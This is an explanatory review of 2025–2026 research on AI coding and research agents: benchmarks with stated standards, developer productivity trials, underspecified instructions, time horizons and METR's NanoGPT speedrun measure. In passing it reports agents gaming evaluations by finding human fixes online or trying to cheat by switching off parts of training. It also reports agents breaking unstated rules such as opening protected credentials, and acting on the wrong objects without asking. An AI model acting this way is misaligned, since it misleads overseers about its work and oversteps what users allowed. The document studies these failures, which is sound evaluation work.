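*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that tests more systematically whether code meets stated standards. It has 150 tasks from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and the criteria for accepting a solution. The agent's instructions include the project's guidelines on tests and style, and a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

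In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, the remaining lines will still be printed in the old place. Under the task's criteria, this is a reason to reject the patch, and a strict reader could say the instructions already ruled it out.

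These scores show that even with stated standards, newer models did not do such work reliably by mid-2026. They do not measure the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge, because they combine correctness with quality. Cognition also chose the tasks to be hard, and it sells a product in this market. The scores may be too high because agents can sometimes look up the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised benchmark gives zero to runs that consult pages containing the solution. METR discarded several runs in August because the agent had found the human fix on GitHub.

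Even the older models might do better with a better setup. METR's review used runs by the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* reports a significant upgrade to the software around the models in February 2026. METR guesses that the older software lowered the test scores and the maintainers' scores about equally.

### Developers who work with an AI

A developer who works alongside an AI can supply both the comments and the unwritten standards. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether working this way saves time. Sixteen developers listed 246 real issues in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each issue. Developers who could use AI mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.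 They all recorded their time up to the end of review, so work that passed its tests but fell short of the project's standards did not count as finished. The 18 tasks in the August experiment came from this trial.

The developers in METR (2025) predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The issues actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than a claim that AI slows developers down.

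The likely explanations for the trial's result resemble the defects in the August experiment. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also found that it didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project. On the August estimates, an attempt at a 1.3-hour task that needs 42 minutes of repair should still save about 36 minutes. But the developer also has to write the request, wait for the result and find out what is wrong with it, and someone who knows the code well could have spent that time writing the change. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial's result may not hold for small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial also doesn't give an effective horizon, because the developer did part of every task.

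The slowdown probably does not hold for newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

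The trial became unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they withheld some tasks in case those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without it. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time, so its estimates of time saved are probably too low.

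Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. Participants found it hard to record their time because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. For later studies, METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Researchers may also choose the tasks, so that developers cannot hold back the work they most want AI to do.

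## Tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions

Some of the patches that maintainers rejected broke project rules that nobody had told the agent about. To isolate the effect of missing instructions, researchers take a task that agents can already do, remove a piece of information from the instructions and run the agents on both versions. They usually keep the files and scoring the same, and they still judge success by the original instructions. If agents succeed less often on the reduced version, the cause is either the missing information or chance, and repeated runs make chance a less likely explanation.

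### A task with one word missing

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, by Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC (2026), describes a case in which a user wants data as a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open. A version of the instruction with details removed asks only for "a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". Without further information, all three models produced JSON, a data exchange format that works poorly in spreadsheets. In other versions, the user mentioned CSV partway through the run. When the mention came a tenth of the way through, the models used the right format from the start. When it came halfway through, two of the three had to discard three to five steps. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

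Most people would have guessed CSV, so the agents' problem in the spreadsheet task was mainly a bad guess. Another task asks for a budget report, and the reduced version leaves out that all figures must be in thousands. The agents' reports were correct but in single units, as a careful person's probably would have been. Better judgment would have been enough for the spreadsheet task, but for the budget report the agents needed to ask about the units.

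### Sorting harmless gaps from harmful ones

Many of these reduced tasks come from a method that Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, developed at the data company Scale AI. A language model reads the full instructions and marks the pieces that someone could remove. Each piece belongs to one of four kinds:

- The goal is what to produce and what counts as finished. "Write the summary" doesn't say for whom or how long.
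- Constraints are rules and thresholds. "List top customers" could mean by revenue or by number of orders.
- Inputs are the data and where to find them, as in "use the latest dataset".
- Context is background knowledge, such as which team "the team" is.

The language model also estimates how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one. The method then removes one or two pieces, favouring those that matter most and are hardest to guess.

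A language model's judgment of what is ambiguous may be wrong, so Pu and colleagues ran agents three times on each reduced version. They classified the gap as benign if every run succeeded, divergent if some runs succeeded and others ended differently, and outcome-critical if all failed. Sometimes all the runs agreed on an answer that was right for the reduced instruction but not for the original. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" may become "find all users", which is a clear request for something else. The researchers discarded these cases as new tasks.

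One study made 233 reduced versions of 13 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. The method looks for important omissions, so the 63% outcome-critical share isn't an estimate of how often an omission in ordinary work causes failure. The reference models also couldn't fully complete four of the 13 tasks even with complete instructions, and any reduced version of those four is likely to count as outcome-critical under the study's definition.

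The final set has 285 reduced versions of tasks from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, MCP-Atlas (which tests whether agents can use real external tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (which consists of real software issues). The table shows how many tasks agents solved at least once in three runs, averaged over the models. In the last column, agents could ask a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that had the original instructions.

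| Benchmark | Full instructions | Reduced instructions | Reduced, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The drop in success depends on the mix of gaps that the researchers chose. Half of the MCP-Atlas versions are outcome-critical, and success on these fell from 95% to about 10%, compared with a fall from 97% to 94% on the benign versions. The success rates in the first column are also probably too high for MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, because a task qualified only if every reference model had already solved it at least once. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, so a second set of runs with full instructions would have had a slightly lower success rate.

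The effect also depends on what kind of information is missing, and this differs between the benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas, removing context had little effect, whereas removing constraints or inputs left most models with success rates between 30% and 50%. In SWE-Bench Pro, removing goals hurt every model's performance the most. Removing inputs hurt much less, perhaps because an agent can search the code for them.

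Questions recovered more than half of the loss on MCP-Atlas but only about a fifth on TheAgentCompany. One reason is that agents often asked about the wrong thing. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the questions, and in runs that failed despite a question, it found that 58% had this fault. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and solved 22 percentage points more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in none, and neither improved.

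All of these agents were told that something might be missing and that they should ask about it. They would probably ask less often in ordinary use.

### AM-Bench: the model and the software around it

A model's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that controls what the model reads and carries out its commands. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. They adapted 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 20 from Harness-Bench, which compares harnesses. Each task has a full version and six reduced ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total.

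Each run got two scores, one for finishing the task and one for following the rules in the full instructions, and succeeded only if it did both. The rules counted even when the agent's instructions left them out. Nobody answered agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues gave each run that asked a question the average score of the same model and harness with full instructions.

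| Version | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
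| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Some of the low scores are weak evidence about the agents' abilities. For example, one fully specified task is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with a missing goal includes the file's name and some things the agent must not do, but not what it should do. A person couldn't do this task either. The right response is to ask what the user wants, but an agent that asks fails here because it gets no answer. The estimates in the last column correct for this, but they are generous because they treat a single question as enough to recover everything that was missing and don't count any rule the agent broke before asking.

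The zero for missing constraints is even less informative. In a scheduling task, the full instructions forbid the agent from opening a file of protected credentials, and the file's description warns that it is private and unnecessary. The reduced version drops the warning and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". This encourages the agent to break the rule, so its failure isn't due only to missing information. The version with ambiguous constraints is fairer because it still forbids "clearly" secret material. More than half of the runs on that version broke the original rules.

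In the table, most agents failed to finish when the goal or the context was unclear. When the rules were unclear, they finished about as often as before, but they did things the user would have forbidden and rarely asked for clarification. A program that checked only the finished product would have missed those actions, much as tests miss defects that maintainers find in code.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions, at 84% and 82%, but the lowest of the five models with reduced instructions, averaging 17% and 14% over the six reduced versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was level with Luna with full instructions, had the highest average over the reduced versions, at 25%. A model's lead on a benchmark with full instructions is therefore weak evidence that it will lead on vague requests.

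Average success varied less between harnesses than between models, but the best harness depended on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on reduced tasks by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The harness had a larger effect on asking. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw. Most of this effect came from NullClaw, where agents asked in 27% of runs on average, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. Among those three, the choice of model affected asking more than the choice of harness did.

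The two studies disagree on whether agents do worse with vague details or missing ones. Pu and colleagues found that agents solved 19% of TheAgentCompany tasks when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail, and 30% when the detail was deleted. They suggest that agents notice the problem when a detail is obviously missing, but guess confidently when it is vague. In AM-Bench, agents succeeded less often with missing information than with vague information, probably because AM-Bench removes much more, sometimes the whole request, and so leaves fewer clues to guess from.

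### Guessing instead of asking

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks at what agents do to a computer system when an instruction is unclear. Its 69 tasks are routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. Each has 32 versions that vary how clearly the user states the action, how precisely they name the object and how much damage a mistake could do. In a vague version, the user might write "the old one" when several objects fit. The agents ran without anyone approving their commands.

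In 56% to 68% of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the model and harness, it changed the wrong object or did more than the user intended. Only one in 32 versions of the requests is fully explicit, so these rates apply mostly to vague ones. Agents chose the wrong object mainly when the instruction didn't identify it uniquely. They were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake could do wide damage, such as a shared or live system.

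Repeated runs in AM-Bench also suggest that agents guessed when the goal was ambiguous. With full instructions, agents solved 85% of tasks at least once in three runs and 67% all three times, so an agent that could do a task usually did it every time. With an ambiguous goal, they solved 40% at least once but only 11% all three times. If they had worked out what the user meant from the available clues, they would have succeeded more consistently.

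Asking every time isn't a good solution, because each question interrupts someone. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user on MCP-Atlas. When told that the user was waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 percentage points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. It kept about two thirds of the benefit with less than half the questions, so it could tell to some extent which gaps mattered.

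Other models may need training to do this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing fact. They trained a small model with two rewards, one of which measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. It outperformed the strongest method they compared it with, which used a larger model. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly in 84% of cases, clear ones included, whether it needed to ask. Both results concern whether a model asks before answering a short request. In a long task, the agent may work for hours before discovering that an instruction is missing or unclear.

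### The cost of a late answer

Gulati and colleagues measured how much it matters when an agent receives missing information. In 84 reduced tasks from LHAW, they gave the agent the missing fact at one of five fixed points, from 10% to 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with full instructions. The fact came in a message that began with something like "By the way", and the agent couldn't ask questions. The researchers tested three models on all three benchmarks and a fourth on MCP-Atlas alone.

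The table shows how many tasks the agents solved at least once in three runs. It leaves out TheAgentCompany, where agents solved at most 29% of tasks even with full instructions, and two groups of tasks from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro that are too small to be useful. It also leaves out the MCP-Atlas tasks where the missing fact was a constraint, because agents solved 12% of them with or without that fact.

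| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

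On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal hardly helped unless it came at the start. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "at 10%" means after the first action or two. The drop from 78% to 50% is a difference of five cases out of the row's 18 combinations of task and model. Answers about inputs became less useful more gradually, probably because agents can find some of the data themselves by searching folders and databases.

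According to the paper's abstract, an agent does worse with an answer in the second half of a run than with no answer. But on SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal raised success from 46% to 71% even at the 90% mark. Late answers may have still helped because code is easy to revise until the agent submits it. The timing also varied less than the column headings suggest, because some of these tasks took only one action when the agent had full instructions. On those tasks, the agent got the answer after its first action in all five conditions.

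Agents also waste work when answers come late. Gulati and colleagues measured the share of pre-answer actions that never appeared in a run with full instructions. When the answer came 90% of the way through the run instead of 10%, this share rose from 0% to 22% on TheAgentCompany and from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because an agent that explores a database without knowing which table it needs may still learn something useful.

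In 300 further runs on TheAgentCompany, the agents could ask questions themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks early enough about goals. But their evidence that early answers matter so much comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, an answer about the goal didn't help at any point.

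How often a model asks in one setup is also a poor guide to how often it will ask in another. Pu and colleagues had given Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly the same message about missing information on the same benchmark, and it asked in 79% of runs. The two studies used different selections of tasks and probably different software around the model.

### What a removed sentence can't reproduce

All of these experiments start with complete instructions, so somebody knows the right answer. Real requests often have no complete version. A manager who asks for a report on falling sales may not know what they want until they have read a draft, and many requests that researchers at AI companies make of agents are just as unsettled. LHAW's simulated user can't represent this because it replies from the original instructions. An agent that only learns to ask for missing instructions would still not know how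 to help someone decide what they want.

Another difference is that people omit what seems obvious to them, while LHAW removes what a language model rates as crucial and hard to guess. The resulting instructions can be odd. In a spreadsheet task, LHAW deleted the requirement to centre the text but left an instruction to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells". But what people find obvious may be harder to recover, because nobody thinks to write it down anywhere.

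Ambiguity can also lie in the environment, for example when two files are both labelled as the final budget. Pu and colleagues change only the instructions, and they note that their method leaves out ambiguity in the environment and requests with several valid readings. Ji and colleagues include objects that fit the same vague description, and AM-Bench includes misleading sources, but in both, one choice is always correct. The four kinds of information are a reasonable starting point for grading how ambiguous a task is, but they would also need to cover conflicts in the environment.

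None of these studies timed people on the reduced versions, so the conversion rule's fixed human time may be wrong for them. If the human baseline rises from t1 to t2, the rule becomes:

h2 / h1 = (t2 / t1) × 2^((logit(p2) − logit(p1)) / β)

AM-Bench reports success in single attempts, so its figures fit this rule. With a slope of 0.6 and unchanged human times, the falls in success on the three ambiguous versions would make the horizon 9 to 14 times shorter. In METR's file-search experiment, the human baseline was 2.2 times as long for the messier version. If people slowed down as much on AM-Bench's tasks, the horizon would be 4 to 6 times shorter with a slope of 0.6, and 11 to 24 times shorter with a slope of 0.4. The 2.2 ratio comes from a single task, so it only illustrates how much the missing human times could matter. People would also fail some of these tasks, particularly where the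 scoring enforces unstated rules.

The tasks are also short. AM-Bench stops each run after five minutes, and most runs on MCP-Atlas and TheAgentCompany take fewer than 50 actions. On a project that takes a person a month, a wrong guess in the first hour could waste far more work, but the agent would also have many more chances to notice the mistake if its environment showed signs of it.

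## Research tasks that need judgment and give slow feedback

In research, unlike in those experiments, often nobody knows the right result. A researcher who picks one of two projects may need half a year to find out whether it was worth doing, and never learns how the other would have gone. METR's capability update of November 2026 presents a few tasks that depend on judgment alongside a new set of time horizons.

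### Week-long tasks with estimated human times

The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and looks at abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for two of the update's main results. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

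Faster growth in time horizons shortens the delay caused by a constant handicap on messy work. If messy conditions divided every model's horizon by ten, agents would reach a given horizon on messy tasks about a year later than on tidy ones. With the older doubling time, the delay would be two years. These estimates hold only if horizons grow as fast on messy work as on tidy work.

If half of all attempts fail and METR wants three successes per task, timing people on a week-long task takes six people a week each. Doing this for 50 such tasks would take about six years of full-time work. According to Faisal, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

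ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in human times matter. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts, for failed attempts and for tasks that no person completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

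The reanalysis couldn't test for one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons are growing faster than the trend shows. Estimated times could introduce the opposite error. If the factor by which they were too high doubled with each tenfold increase in task length, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about five months.

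Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption in METR's logistic curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 with a curve that doesn't assume this. In the new fit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

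This may also explain some of the gap that METR found when maintainers reviewed patches. Most horizons fell from more than half an hour to a few minutes, largely within the flat part of the curve, where a small drop in success rate shows up as a large drop in horizon. The review used SWE-bench tasks, which Fithian's curve may not fit. If it does, equally strict reviewers would shorten a ten-hour horizon by a smaller factor.

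### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

In one of the new judgment tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

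These results seem to conflict. The summary line of Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar, but the article itself reports a "borderline above" rating for Opus 5.5. The rating is more reliable than "not useful" because it is quoted from METR, while "not useful" is the journalists' paraphrase. Both can be true if the bar is lower than what METR would need in order to use a design, since its staff can always write an evaluation themselves. On this reading, the best model is close to an acceptable standard, but nobody at METR would have used its designs in place of their own.

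The result would be much easier to interpret alongside a human comparison, but neither news account reports how often METR's staff find a colleague's or a contractor's design useful. Maintainers often rejected even merged human patches on a second review. Competent people's first drafts of evaluations may also rarely be useful, in which case a score of zero for the models would be less striking.

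Evaluation design gives slow feedback because the flaws in an evaluation often appear only when models attempt it. In METR's file-search task, a slightly wrong document name in the instructions misled o1, and a designer who only read the draft would probably miss such a mistake. To find it, someone has to run models on the task, read the transcripts and work out whether a failure came from the model or from the task. An agent that stops when its design looks finished never gets this feedback, though it could get some by testing the design on another model.

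In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. This is closer to a pure test of judgment, because the model does not need to carry out a long plan or handle a changing environment, and it gets no feedback.

Whether a model does worse than people depends on which people it is compared with and on how METR set the correct scores. No experiment can settle whether a philosophical argument is good, so the obvious standard is agreement with experts. The choice of experts matters, as METR saw when outside contractors graded code far less consistently than the code's maintainers did. If philosophers set the standard, a model could do worse than other philosophers and still match an educated outsider. It could also lose points for unusual views that aren't wrong. But a model that agrees with experts less often than they agree with each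 other would be a poor substitute for one of them, whatever the reason.

An agent that is bad at scoring would also be worse at writing, because it can't improve a draft by rereading it if it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Kwa and colleagues saw something similar in agents that had no easy check for their own solutions. A writing agent that judges its drafts badly will either stop too early or keep making changes that don't help.

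According to Faisal, METR has too few judgment tasks, only a handful, to forecast confidently how fast models will improve at such work. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but those labels don't show whether the pace is closer to a doubling every four months or every twelve. Matt Putz, one of the update's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the move to more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite.

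### What a one percent improvement costs

Some research has a clear measure of success, but each measurement costs money. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for such work, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The measure needs two curves. Let a(x) be the improvement, in percent, that an agent achieves after spending x dollars, and let c be what people spend for each 1%. Then the expenditure horizon E is the point where the curves cross:

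a(E) = E / c

Agents typically make quick gains early and then slow down, while METR assumes that people continue at a roughly steady rate. If agents stopped slowing down before people did, their progress curves would never cross and there would be no time horizon. METR points out that if this were true across the whole field, AI research would be automated by many definitions.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. The contest is fairly close to real AI research. Its participants invented Muon, an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that AI developers have since widely adopted.

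METR estimated c by interviewing two frequent contributors, who implied that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. Using a language model to judge the effort behind past contributions gave a similar figure. METR calls the estimates highly uncertain. According to The Decoder, the contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so the figure includes the labour cost of failed experiments. It doesn't seem to include the cost of the computers they ran on.

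METR made six agent runs with models from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents started from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. The Decoder reports a limit of $10,000 per run and resulting horizons between $0 and $3,300.

| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Time saved per training run | Highest possible expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
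| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | 0.9 seconds | $2,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | 1.3 seconds | $3,750 |

The last two columns follow from METR's definition and starting record. An agent that never achieves more than a 1.5% improvement can't have a horizon above 1.5 × $2,500, however little it spends.

Gains this small are easy to confuse with luck, because training times vary from run to run. Suppose each measurement is off by a random 0.5% or so, and an agent tries 20 changes that do nothing. The fastest of the 20 will look about 0.9% better on average. Averaging 16 runs for every change shrinks the false gain to about 0.2%, but takes 16 times as many runs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seem to have mistaken luck for gains in this way. Their records showed steady progress, but METR found none when it measured the final versions again.

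When feedback is expensive, an agent therefore has to decide which ideas to test and how thoroughly, and this depends partly on judgment. Checking one idea carefully leaves less money for trying others, and a researcher with good instincts can reject most of the bad ideas without testing them.

The dollar figures depend directly on c. If people need $5,000 for each 1%, every ceiling in the table doubles. If c should include people's computing costs, the agents' horizons are too short, because the agents' spending includes the cost of their experiments. METR expects such errors not to change the ranking of the models, and notes that the agents' percentage gains are less sensitive to c than their horizons are.

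The result may also depend on what the models had seen before. METR wanted a starting point recent enough that the models wouldn't know the later records, but old enough that other agents hadn't already used up the easy gains. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train models on the contest. METR is inconsistent about how such training would affect the result, writing in one passage that it would make the horizon unrepresentatively short and in another that it would make the agents look too good.

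An expenditure horizon of $3,300 also does not mean that the agent is worth $3,300. At that budget the agent saves nothing, because people would have made the same progress for the same money. The saving is largest at a smaller budget, where another dollar buys as much progress from the agent as from a person. If an agent gained 1% for its first $500 and then stalled, and people would have needed $2,500 for the same gain, a buyer who stopped at $500 would save $2,000. METR prefers to report the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

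### Cheaper experiments would not have helped much

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR had given the agents constant access to four machines with H100 processors, which they probably used wastefully. It might seem that costly feedback held the agents back.

The definition of the measure suggests otherwise. If Opus 4.8's experiments had been free, a $10,000 run in which they made up 80% of the cost would have cost $2,000. A buyer would have saved more money, but the agent would still have stopped at about 1.5%, so its horizon could have risen from $3,300 to at most $3,750. METR reads the curves the same way and doubts that a more efficient setup would have raised the maximum speed-up.

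METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, as a picker without a ladder can reach only the lower apples. They progress quickly at first and then run out of improvements they can find, and running the same agent again doesn't help. This would explain why two runs don't give twice the gain. The Decoder reports that the speedrun's maintainer gave a similar account of the agents' ideas. About 70% could in principle go into the project, but most were parameter adjustments. The maintainer called a low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one". The models also tried several times to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

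Even so, the speedrun does not show that costly feedback shortens time horizons. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. That is no lower than one would expect for Opus 4.8, since Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tidy suite. The zero for GPT-5 isn't surprising either. Its time horizon was about two and a quarter hours, and in that time a contributor to the speedrun would gain 0.14%, or about an eighth of a second, which METR probably couldn't have detected. The comparison is loose, because a break-even budget differs from a 50% success rate, and METR calls the conversion into hours awkward when experiments make up so much of the cost.

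The speedrun's feedback is also cheap by the standards of AI research, since a test produces a number in less than two minutes. METR points out that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it can see how well a method for training the largest models works. Researchers use small trial runs as a stand-in and then have to judge whether a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one, a judgment the speedrun doesn't require of its agents.

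Newer models seem to get further. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a page published by the company Prime Intellect, reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest that concerns only the optimiser. It ranks models by how much of a fixed gap in score their best run closed. Fable 5 closed 81.7%, Opus 5 closed 53.6% and Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%. By the page's scores, Fable 5 had closed about 40% after 24 hours, so about half of its gain came later in the 8.7-day run. It did not run out of ideas as fast as METR's agents did. But the ranking omits costs and uses only each model's best result, so it can't show whether people would have been cheaper.

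### Weak judgment or too little to train on

Agents may do badly on judgment tasks because developers have had little to train them on. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which a program can supply at almost no cost in coding and mathematics. A choice of research direction is much harder to score. In the half year it might take to learn how one project turned out, a computer could complete 130,000 two-minute training runs one after another, each producing a result. If this is the whole explanation, companies could close much of the performance gap by paying experts to score enough attempts or by building a program that predicts the experts' scores well.

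The other possibility is that current training methods don't produce good judgment even with plenty of scored attempts. Research taste may come from following projects for years and seeing why they failed, and a score at the end of an attempt provides little of that experience. In that case, agents would stay weak at such work even after their training data improved, and their time horizons on tidy tasks would become a steadily worse guide to how well they do it.

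An Epoch AI analysis of whether progress has sped up gives some support to the first explanation. It found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these areas, and programs can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setup. A program scores WeirdML too, so the difference seems to be in training rather than in whether answers can be checked. The evidence is thin because there is only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

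The speedrun is weak evidence the other way. The agents ran out of good ideas even though the task has a clear score and quick tests. But a task can be easy to score without any company having trained a model on it. Opus 5.5's rise to "borderline above the bar" fits both explanations, because either skill at checkable work carries over to judgment or Anthropic found something to train on.

Experiments could separate these explanations better than these comparisons do. The most direct experiment would train a model on expert verdicts in one field, such as maintainers' decisions about patches, and then test it on new cases from that field and others. If the model matched people at judging new patches, a shortage of verdicts was the main problem in that field. If it matched them on patches but got no better at scoring research proposals, companies would need separate verdicts for every kind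 of work, which are slow and expensive to collect when the work takes months to assess. If it improved little even on patches, the main problem would be something other than a lack of data.

Another experiment would test an agent's ability to come up with a good idea separately from its ability to carry one out. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* already has a suitable design. Each of its 19 tasks gives the agent the training script of one speedrun record and asks for the improvement behind the next. Some versions include a hint, which ranges from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. An agent that succeeds only with the hint can do the engineering but lacks the idea, while one that fails either way has a more ordinary problem with code. Because the ideas are public, the test works only with records newer than the model's training data.

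Judgment about ideas should also be tested without any engineering. Someone could collect changes that speedrun contributors had tried, including the many that failed, and ask models and experienced contributors to rank them without seeing the speedrun results. Those results would then be used to score the rankings, so the test would not rely on expert opinion. Varying the number of test runs each side is allowed before ranking would show how much of the gap between models and people comes from limited feedback. If models matched people when both had unlimited tests but did much worse when both had five, they would be poor at using scarce evidence. If they did worse even with unlimited tests, they would be misreading the results they had. Failed ideas would be hard to find, since a public leaderboard records only the successes.

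## Real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

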